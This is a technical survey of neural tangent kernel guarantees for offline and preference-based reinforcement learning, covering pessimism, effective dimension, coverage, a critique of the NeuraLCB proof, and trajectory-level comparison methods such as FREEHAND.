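# Neural tangent kernel bounds for offline and trajectory-level preference-based reinforcement learning

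## Offline preference data, wide networks and pessimism

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions to maximize reward. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner must derive a policy, or rule for choosing actions, from a fixed log of past data. This suits problems where experiments on real people would be risky or slow. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) lists adaptive clinical trials and online education among the applications. In offline preference-based reinforcement learning, the log contains judgements that one course of action was better than another instead of numerical rewards. Companies that build language models collect such judgements from human annotators and use them to train a reward model, a network that scores each response.

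Theorists want to know how many logged comparisons a neural network needs before the resulting policy is provably close to the best one. One way to prove such results is to use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which replaces a very wide network with a linear model that is much easier to analyse. The proofs also require the log to cover good decisions well enough, and they usually need a cautious rule for choosing between options when the data covers some better than others.

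### Decisions and logs

The simplest setting is the contextual bandit. In each round the learner sees a context, such as a patient's record or a user's question, picks one of K actions, and receives a reward. *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (Zhou, Li and Gu, 2019) sets up the version that later neural papers mostly copy. A feature vector x describes each pairing of a context with an action, and the reward is h(x) plus noise, where h is an unknown function with values between 0 and 1. In that paper the learner collects data by choosing actions itself. In the offline variant it instead has n records of context, action and reward that an earlier "behaviour policy" produced.

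Many problems involve a series of decisions, each of which affects the situation at the next. The standard model is the episodic Markov decision process (MDP). An episode begins in a random state s₁. At step t the policy picks an action aₜ, a reward r(sₜ, aₜ) follows, and the process moves to a new state whose distribution depends only on sₜ and aₜ (the Markov property). The episode ends after H decisions, where H is the horizon. The full sequence of states and actions, τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H), is a trajectory. A contextual bandit is the case H = 1.

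J(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π over one episode. The suboptimality of a learned policy π̂ is J(π*) − J(π̂), where π* is the best policy or another policy the analyst wants to match. How large a given suboptimality is depends on the range of the total reward. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, a suboptimality of 1 is the worst possible result for a single decision but only 1% of the range for an episode of H = 100 steps.

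We can treat a language model as a bandit, where a whole response is a single action, or as an MDP, where every token (a word or piece of a word) is an action and the horizon H is hundreds or thousands of steps. A bound that grows with H will therefore differ greatly between the two, even though the text is the same.

### Logged comparisons

A logged comparison consists of two trajectories τ¹ and τ² and a label y, equal to 1 if the annotator preferred τ¹ and 0 otherwise. The usual assumption about the label is the Bradley–Terry model:

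P(y = 1) = σ(R(τ¹) − R(τ²)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

where R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. Equal totals give a coin flip. A difference of 1 gives a 73% chance that the annotator prefers the better trajectory, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Doubling the difference again, to 6, only moves the probability to 99.8%, so comparisons of very good with very bad trajectories carry little information about the size of the gap. This flatness enters the bounds as the link constant κ, one over the smallest slope of σ on the relevant range.

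To fit a scoring function f, one minimises the negative log-likelihood of the labels. Each comparison contributes −log σ(f(τ¹) − f(τ²)) if the annotator preferred τ¹, and −log σ(f(τ²) − f(τ¹)) otherwise. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses this loss for pairs of single actions and adds a penalty (λ/2)‖W − W₀‖², which keeps the network's weights W near their random starting values W₀. For trajectories, f(τ) is typically the sum of the network's scores over the H steps.

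Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding a constant to the reward of every trajectory leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can identify only reward differences, which are enough for choosing a policy. A more serious limitation is that the label does not show which steps were good or bad. Two trajectories of 50 steps involve 100 separate rewards, and the annotator supplies one bit. The model is also a fairly strong assumption about people's preferences. If annotators prefer A to B at odds of 3 to 1, and B to C at 3 to 1, the model implies that they prefer A to C at exactly 9 to 1.

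### Why a very wide network acts as a linear model

Let f(x; W) be the output of a network with weights W on input x. Close to the starting weights, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

f(x; W) ≈ f(x; W₀) + ⟨∇f(x; W₀), W − W₀⟩.

The gradient ∇f here is the derivative of the output with respect to each weight, so it has as many entries as the network has weights. Zhou and colleagues remove the first term by a trick at initialisation: they build the starting network from two identical halves with opposite signs at the output, and feed both halves the same input, so that the two contributions cancel and f(x; W₀) = 0. What remains is

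f(x; W) ≈ ⟨∇f(x; W₀), W − W₀⟩.

The gradient at W₀ does not change during training, so it is a fixed feature vector φ(x) for the input x. The model can still be nonlinear in x, but it is linear in W − W₀, the only quantity that training changes.

A wide network can change its output substantially while its weights move so little that a first-order Taylor expansion in the weights stays accurate. Take a network with one hidden layer of m units, a smooth activation function and an output scaled by 1/√m. Training shifts the weights of each unit by roughly 1/√m, and each shift changes the output by roughly 1/m. These m changes point in the same direction and add up to a change of ordinary size. The curvature that the expansion omits contributes roughly m^(−3/2) per unit, hence 1/√m in total, which vanishes as the network widens. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any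 Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that under squared loss and a small enough learning rate, the gap between a deep network and its linear version also stays of order one over the square root of the width throughout training.

The kernel comes in through the inner product k(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩, which measures how similar two inputs are from the point of view of gradient descent. This is the NTK. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced it and proved that in the limit of infinite width it no longer depends on the random draw of the weights and stays constant during training. Suppose now that gradient descent with very small steps minimises the squared error on n data points. Let u be the vector of the network's current predictions on those points, y the vector of observed rewards, and H (here the n × n matrix of kernel values, not the horizon) the kernel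 matrix. The chain rule gives

du/dt = −H(u − y).

An error at one data point therefore shifts the predictions at all the others, in proportion to their kernel similarity. Along each eigenvector of H, the error decays exponentially at a rate equal to the eigenvalue, so training fits the directions with the largest eigenvalues first. If training runs to convergence, the prediction at a new input x is the kernel regression formula k(x, X) H⁻¹ y, where k(x, X) lists the similarities between x and the n data points. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* that a sufficiently wide finite network reaches this prediction to any chosen tolerance.

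"Wide enough" means a width that grows as a high power of the amount of data. One lemma of Zhou and colleagues requires a width of at least the fourth power of the number of context–action pairs. Their synthetic experiment used a network of width 20, whereas the lemma would require about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ before counting its other factors.

The analysis explicitly assumes only that the reward function is bounded. The lemma shows that, for any bounded h, some weight vector W* near W₀ reproduces h exactly on the data points. But the distance from W₀ to W* can be as large as √(2hᵀH⁻¹h) (after scaling by the width, and with h now the vector of true rewards on those points). This quantity reappears in the final bound, so the bound still depends on an implicit assumption about the reward. The quantity is small when the reward varies along the dominant directions of the kernel and can be very large when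 the reward varies along the weak ones.

How closely real networks follow the kernel is partly an empirical question. Lee and colleagues found close agreement for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, an image-classification dataset. On the same dataset, Arora and colleagues got 77% accuracy from their best exact kernel and about 83% from the matching convolutional network, and concluded that finite width has benefits that the kernel theory does not capture. The loss also affects how well the kernel describes training. The closed-form solution above holds for squared loss, whereas Bradley–Terry training uses a logistic loss, a form of cross-entropy. Lee and colleagues observed that under cross-entropy some outputs keep growing late in training, and the linear approximation can then become much worse. A penalty on ‖W − W₀‖² like the one Verma and colleagues use limits that growth.

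### Effective dimension

Classical bounds for linear models grow with the number of features. Here that is the number of weights, which far exceeds the number of data points, so those bounds are worthless. The NTK literature uses the effective dimension instead:

d̃ = log det(I + H/λ) / log(1 + n/λ),

where H is again the kernel matrix on n points and λ > 0 is the strength of the penalty on moving the weights. The log-determinant is a sum of log(1 + eigenvalue/λ) over the n eigenvalues of H. A direction with an eigenvalue far below λ adds almost nothing to it, and a strong direction adds only a logarithm.

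Let n = 1,000 and λ = 1. If the data fill ten directions equally, H has ten eigenvalues of 100 and the rest are zero, so d̃ = 10 × log(101) / log(1,001) ≈ 6.7. If every data point is unrelated to every other, H has a thousand eigenvalues of 1. These also add up to 1,000, but d̃ = 1,000 × log(2) / log(1,001) ≈ 100.

The contrast increases as the logged dataset grows. In the better bounds, statistical error scales as √(d̃/n), and the table shows how this quantity changes with ten times more data.

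| Eigenvalues of H (λ = 1) | d̃ at n = 1,000 | √(d̃/n) | d̃ at n = 10,000 | √(d̃/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, each equal to n/10 | 6.7 | 0.08 | 7.5 | 0.03 |
| n, each equal to 1 | 100 | 0.32 | 753 | 0.27 |

With a flat spectrum, extra data barely help, and some bounds even get looser as data are added. NeuralUCB, the algorithm of Zhou and colleagues, has a bound on regret (the total reward lost while learning) of order d̃√T over T rounds, or d̃/√T per round. With one data point per round and the flat spectrum, the per-round bound is about 3.2 after 1,000 rounds and 7.5 after 10,000, although no round can lose more than 1. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (2023) shows more generally that, in the worst case, the bounds for NeuralUCB and a related algorithm grow at least linearly in T. The algorithms themselves may do much better than these bounds.

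Raising λ lowers d̃. In the flat example, λ = 10 reduces it from 100 to about 21. Raising λ also adds bias, because penalised kernel regression keeps only a fraction, eigenvalue/(eigenvalue + λ), of the signal in each direction. In the flat example, this fraction is one half at λ = 1 and one eleventh at λ = 10.

Papers also define d̃ differently, so their values are not directly comparable. Zhou and colleagues compute the matrix over all K actions in every round, including those the learner did not take. Verma and colleagues drop the denominator, build the matrix from differences between pairs of actions and rescale it by the slope of σ. Dropping the denominator alone would change 6.7 and 100 to 46 and 693.

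### Pessimism

Suppose a log covers two actions with rewards between 0 and 1. Action A appears 400 times with an average reward of 0.70, and action B appears once with a reward of 1. A learner that picks the action with the higher average chooses B. If B's reward is actually 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, 40% of such logs will show a reward of 1 for B, and in those cases the learner loses about 0.30 in expected reward by choosing B over A. An online learner would discover the mistake by trying B again, which an offline learner cannot do.

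A pessimistic learner chooses the option with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the highest estimate. For n observations, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% lower bound equal to the average minus a margin of √(log(20)/(2n)). For A, the margin is 0.06 and the lower bound is 0.64. For B, the margin is 1.22, which puts the lower bound below zero, B's minimum possible reward, so the learner picks A.

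Jiang and Xie use the argument for this guarantee as their model for the harder cases. If the lower bounds are valid, the chosen action is worth at least its lower bound, which is at least the lower bound of the best action. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the best action's true value and its lower bound. Poor estimates of the other actions do not affect this bound. The loss is at most about 0.12 if A is the best action. If B is the best, the bound is uninformative, but the learner is still guaranteed to do about as well as A.

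For a linearised network, which has no counts to divide by, the margin is a multiple of √(φ(x)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(x)), where Λ = λI + Σ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ and the sum runs over the logged data. If every action had its own feature, this would reduce to 1/√(λ + count), much as in the example. In general, an input gets a small margin when its gradient features resemble those of many logged inputs, even if the log never contained that exact input. NeuralUCB adds such a margin to encourage exploration. *Offline Neural Contextual Bandits* (Nguyen-Tang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) introduces NeuraLCB, which is designed for fixed logs and subtracts the margin instead.

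### Coverage

Pessimism doesn't help if the log contains nothing about good decisions. The proofs measure how well the log covers the target policy using a density ratio, which is how much more often something occurs under the target policy than in the log. The largest such ratio is the coverage coefficient C, which is infinite if the target policy ever visits something absent from the log.

For single steps, the state-action coverage C_sa is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between the target policy's frequency of visiting that state and taking that action and the frequency in the log. For whole trajectories, C_tr is the largest ratio between the probability of a trajectory under the target policy and its probability under the behaviour policy. The environment's own randomness is the same in both probabilities and cancels, which leaves

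C_tr = max over τ of ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_log(aₜ | sₜ).

A product of H ratios can be enormous. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with a one-state, two-action MDP, where the behaviour policy picks each action with probability 1/2 at every step and the target policy always takes the same action. C_sa is 2 for any horizon, but C_tr is 2^H, which is 1,024 for ten steps and over a million for twenty. Trajectory coverage stays moderate only if the target policy is very close to the behaviour policy. Even a ratio of 1.05 per step compounds to 2.7 over 20 steps and about 17,000 over 200.

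C_sa never exceeds C_tr, so a bound that needs only C_sa is at least as good in this respect. When the data include a reward for every step, algorithms that estimate the value of each state and action can use the Markov property to obtain such a bound, though they need further assumptions about the functions they fit. When each label instead compares two entire trajectories, it is much less obvious that single-step coverage is enough.

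The other distinction is which policies the log has to cover. An algorithm that maximises estimated value may be misled by an overestimate of any policy it considers, so its guarantee depends on the largest coverage coefficient among those policies. Jiang and Xie describe a decision tree with A actions at each of H levels where, for any log, some policy has a coefficient of at least A^H. With pessimism, the guarantee requires coverage of only the target policy. A log of competent behaviour can provide this even if it contains almost nothing about bad policies, which is roughly what one would hope for from real data.

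Density ratios can also overstate how poorly the logged data cover the target policy. In a linear model, the data must cover only the feature directions that the target policy uses, and Jiang and Xie point out that a coefficient based on these features can be finite where the density ratio is infinite. Since the NTK turns a network into a linear model, an NTK analysis could in principle use such a coefficient.

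Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, observed that nearly all sample-size guarantees have the same shape: coverage times a measure of complexity times a power of the horizon, divided by ε², where ε is the acceptable suboptimality. Steier offers this pattern as a reading aid, not a theorem. If we take it at face value and ignore the horizon factor and logarithms, an effective dimension of 6.7 and ε = 0.1 would require about 1,300 comparisons when the coverage C is 2 and about 690,000 when C is 1,024. Human preference data add the link constant and labels that cover many steps at once, and the reward models trained on such data are much narrower than the proofs require. It remains open whether linearisation, effective dimension, pessimism and coverage still combine under those conditions into a useful guarantee for logged human comparisons.

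## 2021: a pessimistic bound for offline neural contextual bandits

NeuraLCB combines wide networks, effective dimension, pessimism and coverage of a single target policy in one guarantee. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues worked in the easiest setting, where each record holds one decision and a numerical reward, and stated a suboptimality bound of order C·√d̃/√n for n records. But the proof appears to contain an algebraic error, and correcting it removes the guarantee.

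### Earlier guarantees

Before NeuraLCB, pessimistic guarantees for offline bandits covered tabular and linear models. In the tabular case, the learner keeps a separate estimate for every action in each of S contexts. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) proves that a pessimistic learner's suboptimality in this case is of order √(S(C − 1)/n) + S/n, and the log has to cover only the target policy. If the log consists entirely of the target policy's choices, C is 1 and only S/n remains, which is the error from contexts that never appeared in the log. With 100 contexts, C = 2 and 10,000 records, the bound is about 0.11 before constants and logarithms. But images and free text hardly ever repeat exactly, so S is at least as large as n and the bound is useless.

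Linear models share information between contexts through a feature vector of dimension d. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues list d/√n as the existing pessimistic rate for n records, which assumes that the data came from a policy that explored widely. If the features are a network's gradients, d is the number of weights. Even the small network in their synthetic experiments has 420 weights, so d/√n is 4.2 at 10,000 records, which is more than the maximum possible loss of 1 per decision.

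Three of the four NeuraLCB authors, Nguyen-Tang, Gupta and Venkatesh, had also studied narrow networks with Hung Tran-The. That analysis used no pessimism and assumed that the log covers all contexts and actions and that the optimiser always finds the best fit. Its rate is √C·n^(−α/(2(α+d))), where α measures the smoothness of the reward and d is the input dimension. For α = 2 and d = 20, the error falls as n^(−1/22), so halving it takes about four million times as much data.

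### One pass over the log

NeuraLCB starts from the symmetric initialisation that makes the network output zero, and from the matrix Λ₀ = λI. It then goes through the log once. Write g(x) = ∇f(x; Wₜ₋₁)/√m for the scaled gradient at the current weights, where m is the width. For record t, with context xₜ, action aₜ and reward rₜ, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. It defines a policy π̂ₜ from the first t − 1 records. In any context, π̂ₜ picks the action whose feature vector x has the highest lower confidence bound, f(x; Wₜ₋₁) − βₜ₋₁√(g(x)ᵀΛₜ₋₁⁻¹g(x)).
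2. It adds the logged action's gradient to the covariance matrix: Λₜ = Λₜ₋₁ + g gᵀ.
3. It takes one gradient step on the squared error for this record plus the penalty (mλ/2)‖W − W₀‖².

After n records, the algorithm returns one of the policies π̂₁, …, π̂ₙ, drawn uniformly at random. This is a strange choice in practice, since the early policies are based on very little data, but it makes the proof easier. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues note that one can use the latest policy instead. Because the algorithm never retrains the network from scratch, its computation grows in proportion to n, whereas they say NeuralUCB's grows as n².

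This network multiplies its output by √m, so its raw gradient has a length of order √m. Dividing by √m gives the scaled gradient g a length of order 1 at any width.

### The theorem and its factors

Theorem 4.1 assumes that all nK context–action vectors have length 1 and that the smallest eigenvalue of their kernel matrix, λ₀, is positive. It also requires the network's width to exceed a polynomial in n, K, 1/λ₀ and other quantities, and each context to be independent of all earlier records.

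The coverage condition requires π*(a | xₜ) ≤ C·μ(a | xₜ, earlier records) for every action a and round t, where μ is the behaviour policy. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues call this empirical single-policy concentration, "empirical" because it concerns only the contexts in the log. If the behaviour policy takes the best action with probability at least 1/4 in every round, C is at most 4, even if it rarely tries the others.

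Under these conditions, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ the expected suboptimality is at most

C√((d̃ log(1 + nK/λ) + 2)/n) + C/√n + 2/n + √(2 log((10n + 4)/δ)/n).

Ignoring logarithms, this is C·√d̃/√n.

If the lower bounds are valid, the pessimistic policy π̂ₜ loses at most twice the margin of the best action in context xₜ, plus linearisation errors that vanish as the network widens. The action logged in that round may not be the best one, but by the coverage condition the best action's expected margin is at most C times that of the logged action, which is how the factor C enters the bound.

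The last step is to bound the logged actions' own margins. A record with a large margin points in a direction that earlier records cover poorly. Adding it to Λ reduces later margins in that direction, so large margins cannot keep occurring. The squared margins, before multiplication by β, sum to at most 2 log(det Λₙ / det λI). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the average margin by a multiple of √(log det/n), which gives the factors √d̃ and 1/√n in the final bound.

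The parameter count does not enter the log-determinant directly, even though Λₙ has a row for every weight. If M is the matrix whose columns are the n logged gradients, then det(I + MMᵀ/λ) = det(I + MᵀM/λ). The matrix MᵀM is only n × n, and its entries are kernel similarities between records. Weight directions orthogonal to every logged gradient multiply the determinant by 1, so they add nothing to its logarithm.

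The last term of the bound accounts for generalization to new contexts. The algorithm fixes π̂ₜ before it reads record t, so xₜ is a fresh test case for that policy. A standard concentration inequality bounds the difference between the policies' average loss on these n test cases and the average of their expected losses, which equals the expected loss of a policy drawn at random from the n. Without this argument, the proof would need a bound that holds for every network the training could produce, and such bounds tend to be vacuous for very wide networks.

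None of these steps requires the actions to be independent. The determinant inequality holds for any sequence of actions, and the coverage condition is already conditional on the past. The log may therefore come from an algorithm that was learning as it collected the data, as many real logs do. But earlier actions must not affect later contexts, which rules out cases such as a patient returning in a condition caused by the last treatment. The behaviour policy must also randomise. NeuralUCB picks its action deterministically given the past, so a single round in which it picks anything but the best action makes C infinite.

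### A missing factor of √m

The theorem sets the confidence width to

βₜ = √(λ + c²tL) · (√(t/λ) + √(nK/λ₀)) / √m,

where L is the depth and c is a constant. Since g has an ordinary size, the penalty βₜ√(gᵀΛ⁻¹g) shrinks to zero as the network widens, while the rewards stay between 0 and 1. At the widths the theorem requires, the penalty is negligible.

The problem arises in the proof of Lemma A.1, where βₜ bounds the distance between the trained weights Wₜ and the weights W* that reproduce the reward in the linear model. Both lie within order 1/√m of W₀, so the factor 1/√m in βₜ is correct. Converting that distance into an error in predicted reward requires multiplying by the size of the full gradient, ∇f = √m·g. The margin should therefore be √m·βₜ·√(gᵀΛ⁻¹g), but the proof uses βₜ√(gᵀΛ⁻¹g). In NeuralUCB the two factors cancel, because Zhou and colleagues bound the distance between weights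 by γₜ/√m and use γₜ√(gᵀΛ⁻¹g) as the margin.

The error affects the final bound. Its leading term is really C√(d̃/n) times a multiple of βₙ, and the proof picks m large enough for that multiplier to be at most 1. A still wider network would make the multiplier arbitrarily small, so C and d̃ would disappear from the guarantee. With √m restored, the multiplier grows in proportion to n, because the size of Λ and the distance between weights each contribute a factor of √n. The bound becomes C√(d̃n), which increases with more data and is vacuous.

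Two checks suggest that this is more than a typographical error. Lemma A.1 applies to every policy, including π̂₁, which the algorithm defines before it reads any record. For a wide enough network, the lemma would imply that π̂₁ is nearly optimal.

The second check concerns Theorem 4.1 itself, which sets a maximum learning rate but no minimum. Suppose one action always has reward 1, the other always has reward 0, and the worse action makes up 60% of the log, so C = 2.5. A network that barely trains predicts about 0 for both actions. Nearly every policy then picks the worse action, because it was logged more often and so has the smaller penalty, and the loss is close to 1. (*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* separately proves that choosing the most-logged action can fail.) If each action's features hardly vary between rounds, d̃ is about 2, and the printed bound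 for 10,000 records is roughly 0.2 at 95% confidence. The loss is well above that bound, so the theorem cannot hold as printed.

The effect of pessimism depends on which version of β is used. With 10,000 records, 30 actions, and the depth, λ, λ₀ and all unspecified constants set to 1, one of the theorem's conditions requires a width of about 8 × 10²¹. The printed βₙ is then below one millionth, so the policy is effectively greedy. The corrected multiplier, √m·βₙ, is about 65,000. With it, even an action with 5,000 similar records would have a margin of around 900, while rewards are at most 1. The learner would therefore choose whichever action most resembles the log, regardless of predicted reward.

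The corrected multiplier is so large because the proof uses only how far the weights can be from W₀, and not the fact that training fits the observed rewards. Zhou and colleagues use both, and their γₜ is of order √d̃ plus a term for the size of W* − W₀. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues report a bound that improves on NeuralUCB's by a factor of √d̃. This saving seems to come from the missing √m, although they attribute it to regressing directly toward W* rather than toward the best fit to the data.

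A sound version would probably have the rate C·d̃/√n, where d̃ may itself grow with n. *VIPeR* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2023) obtains this order for single decisions as a special case of a bound for sequential ones, using a network fitted to all the logged data. At n = 1,000 and C = 1, the change raises the figure from 0.08 to 0.21 when the data are spread equally over ten directions, and from 0.32 to 3.2 when every data point is unrelated to the others.

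Their result also assumes that an infinitely wide network can represent the reward with bounded coefficients. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, although Nguyen-Tang and colleagues describe their bound as holding for any bounded reward. If the reward of each new context were in effect an independent coin flip, no amount of logged data would help, however small d̃ was. It is unclear whether one gradient step per record can achieve C·d̃/√n, because the NeuraLCB proof does not analyze how well a single pass fits the rewards.

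### Experiments with a tuned penalty

Nguyen-Tang and colleagues ran their experiments on a rather different algorithm from the one they analysed. They replaced the theoretical βₜ with a constant, chosen by grid search from six values between 0.01 and 10, and set λ to 0.1, although the theorem requires at least 1. They trained with the Adam optimiser and used the latest policy instead of a randomly chosen one. They also kept only the diagonal of Λ. The network for their largest dataset has about 784,000 weights, so the full matrix would have some 600 billion entries. The experiments therefore test pessimism as a practical heuristic, with a penalty large enough to affect decisions.

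The synthetic problems had 20-dimensional contexts, 30 actions and up to 10,000 records, with a network of width 20. Two reward functions were quadratic and one was a cosine. One of the quadratics reaches 10, which is outside the range the theorem allows. Four other problems used real datasets, a network of width 100 and up to 15,000 records. In Mushroom, the learner decides whether to eat a mushroom. The reward is 5 for eating an edible one, 5 or −35 with equal probability for eating a poisonous one, and 0 for declining. The other three problems give a reward of 1 for correctly classifying the state of a space shuttle's radiator system (Statlog), a person's occupation (Adult) or a handwritten digit (MNIST).

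NeuraLCB had the lowest average suboptimality over ten runs on all seven problems. The most informative comparison is with NeuralGreedy, which trains the same network in the same way but without a penalty. The two were close on one of the quadratic rewards, but NeuraLCB did much better on the real datasets.

This is decent evidence that a penalty can help, though the tuning weakens it somewhat. At β = 0.01 NeuraLCB is nearly greedy, so the best of six settings is unlikely to do much worse than NeuralGreedy. Choosing among the settings also requires a measure of each policy's quality, which a fixed log does not directly provide.

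The other reservation is that the behaviour policy already took the best action at least 90% of the time, which makes C at most 1.11. On MNIST, about nine in ten logged image-label pairs were therefore correct, so a penalty on pairs unlike the logged ones would steer the learner towards the right label even without reward information. None of the five baselines simply imitates the log, so the experiments cannot separate this effect from better handling of uncertainty.

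A harder test on Statlog and MNIST partly answers this. The behaviour policy followed the optimal policy with probability 0.1 and otherwise followed a linear learner that was still exploring, so C could be as high as 10. NeuralGreedy got noticeably worse, especially on MNIST, while NeuraLCB still performed well.

Nguyen-Tang and colleagues also compared a single pass, with one update per record, against 100 updates on random batches of 50 earlier records. The batches helped on the cosine reward, but single updates were clearly better on the real datasets. The researchers suspect that repeated training on the same records caused overfitting.

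### The linearised model barely worked

One of the baselines, NeuralLinLCB, fits a linear model with a pessimistic penalty to gradients frozen at W₀. This is the linearised network that the theory relies on. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues report that both NeuralLinLCB and a greedy version "barely" worked on any dataset. Zhou and colleagues had found a smaller gap of the same kind in the online setting, where NeuralUCB outperformed a variant with frozen gradients.

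The trained and frozen models made clearly different predictions, but they would have made nearly the same ones if the experimental networks had been in the regime that the proof assumes. NeuraLCB's good results therefore come from networks whose features changed during training. The NTK analysis excludes such networks, so even a corrected theorem would not explain these results.

The neural tangent kernel itself may still be able to learn these rewards. At width 20, the frozen model has 420 random features, which may approximate the infinite-width kernel poorly. Arora and colleagues reached 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a hard problem, with the exact kernel.

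The diagonal approximation may also have hurt the frozen model much more than NeuraLCB. NeuraLCB uses Λ only for its penalty, whereas the frozen model also uses Λ⁻¹ to compute its regression weights. Without the off-diagonal entries, the regression fits each feature as if it were the only one. With ten identical features and a reward that is always 1, each feature gets a weight of about 1 and the model predicts about 10. Gradient features overlap heavily, so such errors could account for much of the failure. Nguyen-Tang and Arora later found that NeuraLCB with the full matrix did not always beat the diagonal version, but that comparison did not test the frozen model's regression. A fair test would run the exact infinite-width kernel, or a much wider frozen network with its full covariance matrix, on the same logs.

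## 2023: learning from logged comparisons of whole trajectories

NeuraLCB's bound assumes a numerical reward in every record. Two papers in 2023 replaced the rewards with comparisons and proved that a pessimistic learner can still perform nearly as well as any policy the log covers, though neither analyses how a network trains. One assumes that rewards are linear in known features. The other allows almost any class of reward functions, but its guarantee may require the log to cover whole trajectories, and the lower bounds supporting that requirement use a rather special kind of log.

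### A linear reward fitted to comparisons

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treats a language model as a contextual bandit whose actions are whole responses. The reward is ⟨θ*, φ(s, a)⟩, where φ is a fixed, known vector of d features and θ* is unknown. φ would usually be the pretrained network without its last layer, so fitting θ means training a new last layer.

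Each comparison of two actions a and a′ in a context s contributes a difference vector x = φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′). The learner picks the θ̂ that maximises the Bradley–Terry likelihood of the labels, among vectors of length at most B. How accurate θ̂ is depends on the direction, and the matrix Σ = (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ records how often the log tests each one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ f, where f = c√(κ²(d + log(1/δ))/n + λB²).

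Here ‖u‖_A means √(uᵀAu), c is a constant and κ is the link constant. The proof shows that the average negative log-likelihood has curvature of at least Σ/κ, and that its gradient at θ* consists only of label noise, with a size of about √(d/n). With that much curvature and so small a gradient, its minimum must be close to θ*.

The vectors θ that satisfy the inequality form an ellipsoid around θ̂. It is narrow in directions that many comparisons test and wide in the others. The pessimistic policy maximises the lowest value that any θ in the ellipsoid gives it:

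Ĵ(π) = (φ̄_π − v)ᵀθ̂ − f·‖φ̄_π − v‖_{(Σ+λI)⁻¹},

where φ̄_π is the average feature vector of the actions π chooses and v is a reference vector, which matters more than it seems to at first. NeuraLCB subtracts a margin in every context separately. Here a single margin applies to the policy's average features, and by the triangle inequality it is never larger than the average of the separate margins.

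The suboptimality is then at most 2f·‖φ̄_π* − v‖_{(Σ+λI)⁻¹}. Only the target policy's features appear in the coverage factor, and the rate is √(d/n). Zhu and colleagues also prove that, if κ is treated as a constant and the log is large enough, no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same coverage.

### When the best-fitting reward misleads

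Practitioners usually skip the ellipsoid and optimise the policy against θ̂ directly. Zhu and colleagues construct a four-action bandit with true parameter θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9) in which this fails no matter how large the log is.

| Action | Features | True reward | Logged comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1, all against a₂ |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | n − 1 against a₁, one against a₃ |
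| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one, against a₂ |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

The first coordinate of θ affects only the single comparison between a₂ and a₃. With probability 0.27 the annotator prefers a₂, the worse of the two. The likelihood then keeps rising with the first coordinate until the length limit stops it, and the fitted reward ranks a₁ and a₂ above the other actions. The learner loses at least 1 compared with a₄. More comparisons of a₁ with a₂ don't help, so the expected loss stays at about 0.27 for large n. (The published proof settles for 0.1.)

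The pessimistic learner avoids this. With v = 0, if the ellipsoid contains θ*, the lower bounds of a₁ and a₂ cannot exceed their true rewards, which are negative, while the lower bound of a₃ is 0. The learner therefore picks a₃ or a₄ and loses at most 0.1. As n grows, it settles on a₄, even though a₄ appears in no comparison, because the features of a₄ equal those of a₁ minus those of a₂, and the log contains n − 1 comparisons of a₁ with a₂. Under a density-ratio measure, a₄ would count as uncovered. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the fitted parameters converged in the directions covered by the log, but the policy based on them stayed poor, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrank.

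The same analysis extends to trajectories if the learner knows the transition probabilities. The difference vector becomes the difference between the two trajectories' features, each summed over the H steps. The rest of the argument still holds, but the link constant can now grow exponentially with H.

### FREEHAND: pessimism without a parameter vector

An ellipsoid makes sense only for a model with a parameter vector that can be estimated from comparisons. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) drops this requirement. Its algorithm, FREEHAND, takes an arbitrary class G of reward functions that score a whole trajectory between 0 and r_max. The score need not be a sum over steps and could be, for example, a grade for an entire essay. If it isn't a sum, the best policy may depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode.

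The log contains n pairs of trajectories, with the first of each pair drawn from a distribution μ₀ and the second, independently, from μ₁. Given the transition probabilities, FREEHAND works as follows:

1. It finds the reward function r̂ in G with the highest likelihood for the n labels.
2. It keeps every function in G whose log-likelihood is within ζ of that maximum. These functions form the confidence set.
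3. It returns the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all r in the confidence set, of J(π; r) − E[r(τ)], where J(π; r) is the policy's expected score under r and the expectation is over trajectories τ from a reference distribution μ_ref.

The subtraction in step 3 is needed because comparisons identify only reward differences. Suppose there are three trajectories, X, Y and Z, with true rewards of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6. Every function in G gives Z its correct reward. The log compares X with Y so many times that the difference of 0.5 is beyond doubt, but X could still have any reward from 0.5 to 1. Without a reference, the worst case is 0.5 for X and 0.6 for Z, so the learner picks Z and loses 0.3, however many more times X and Y are compared.

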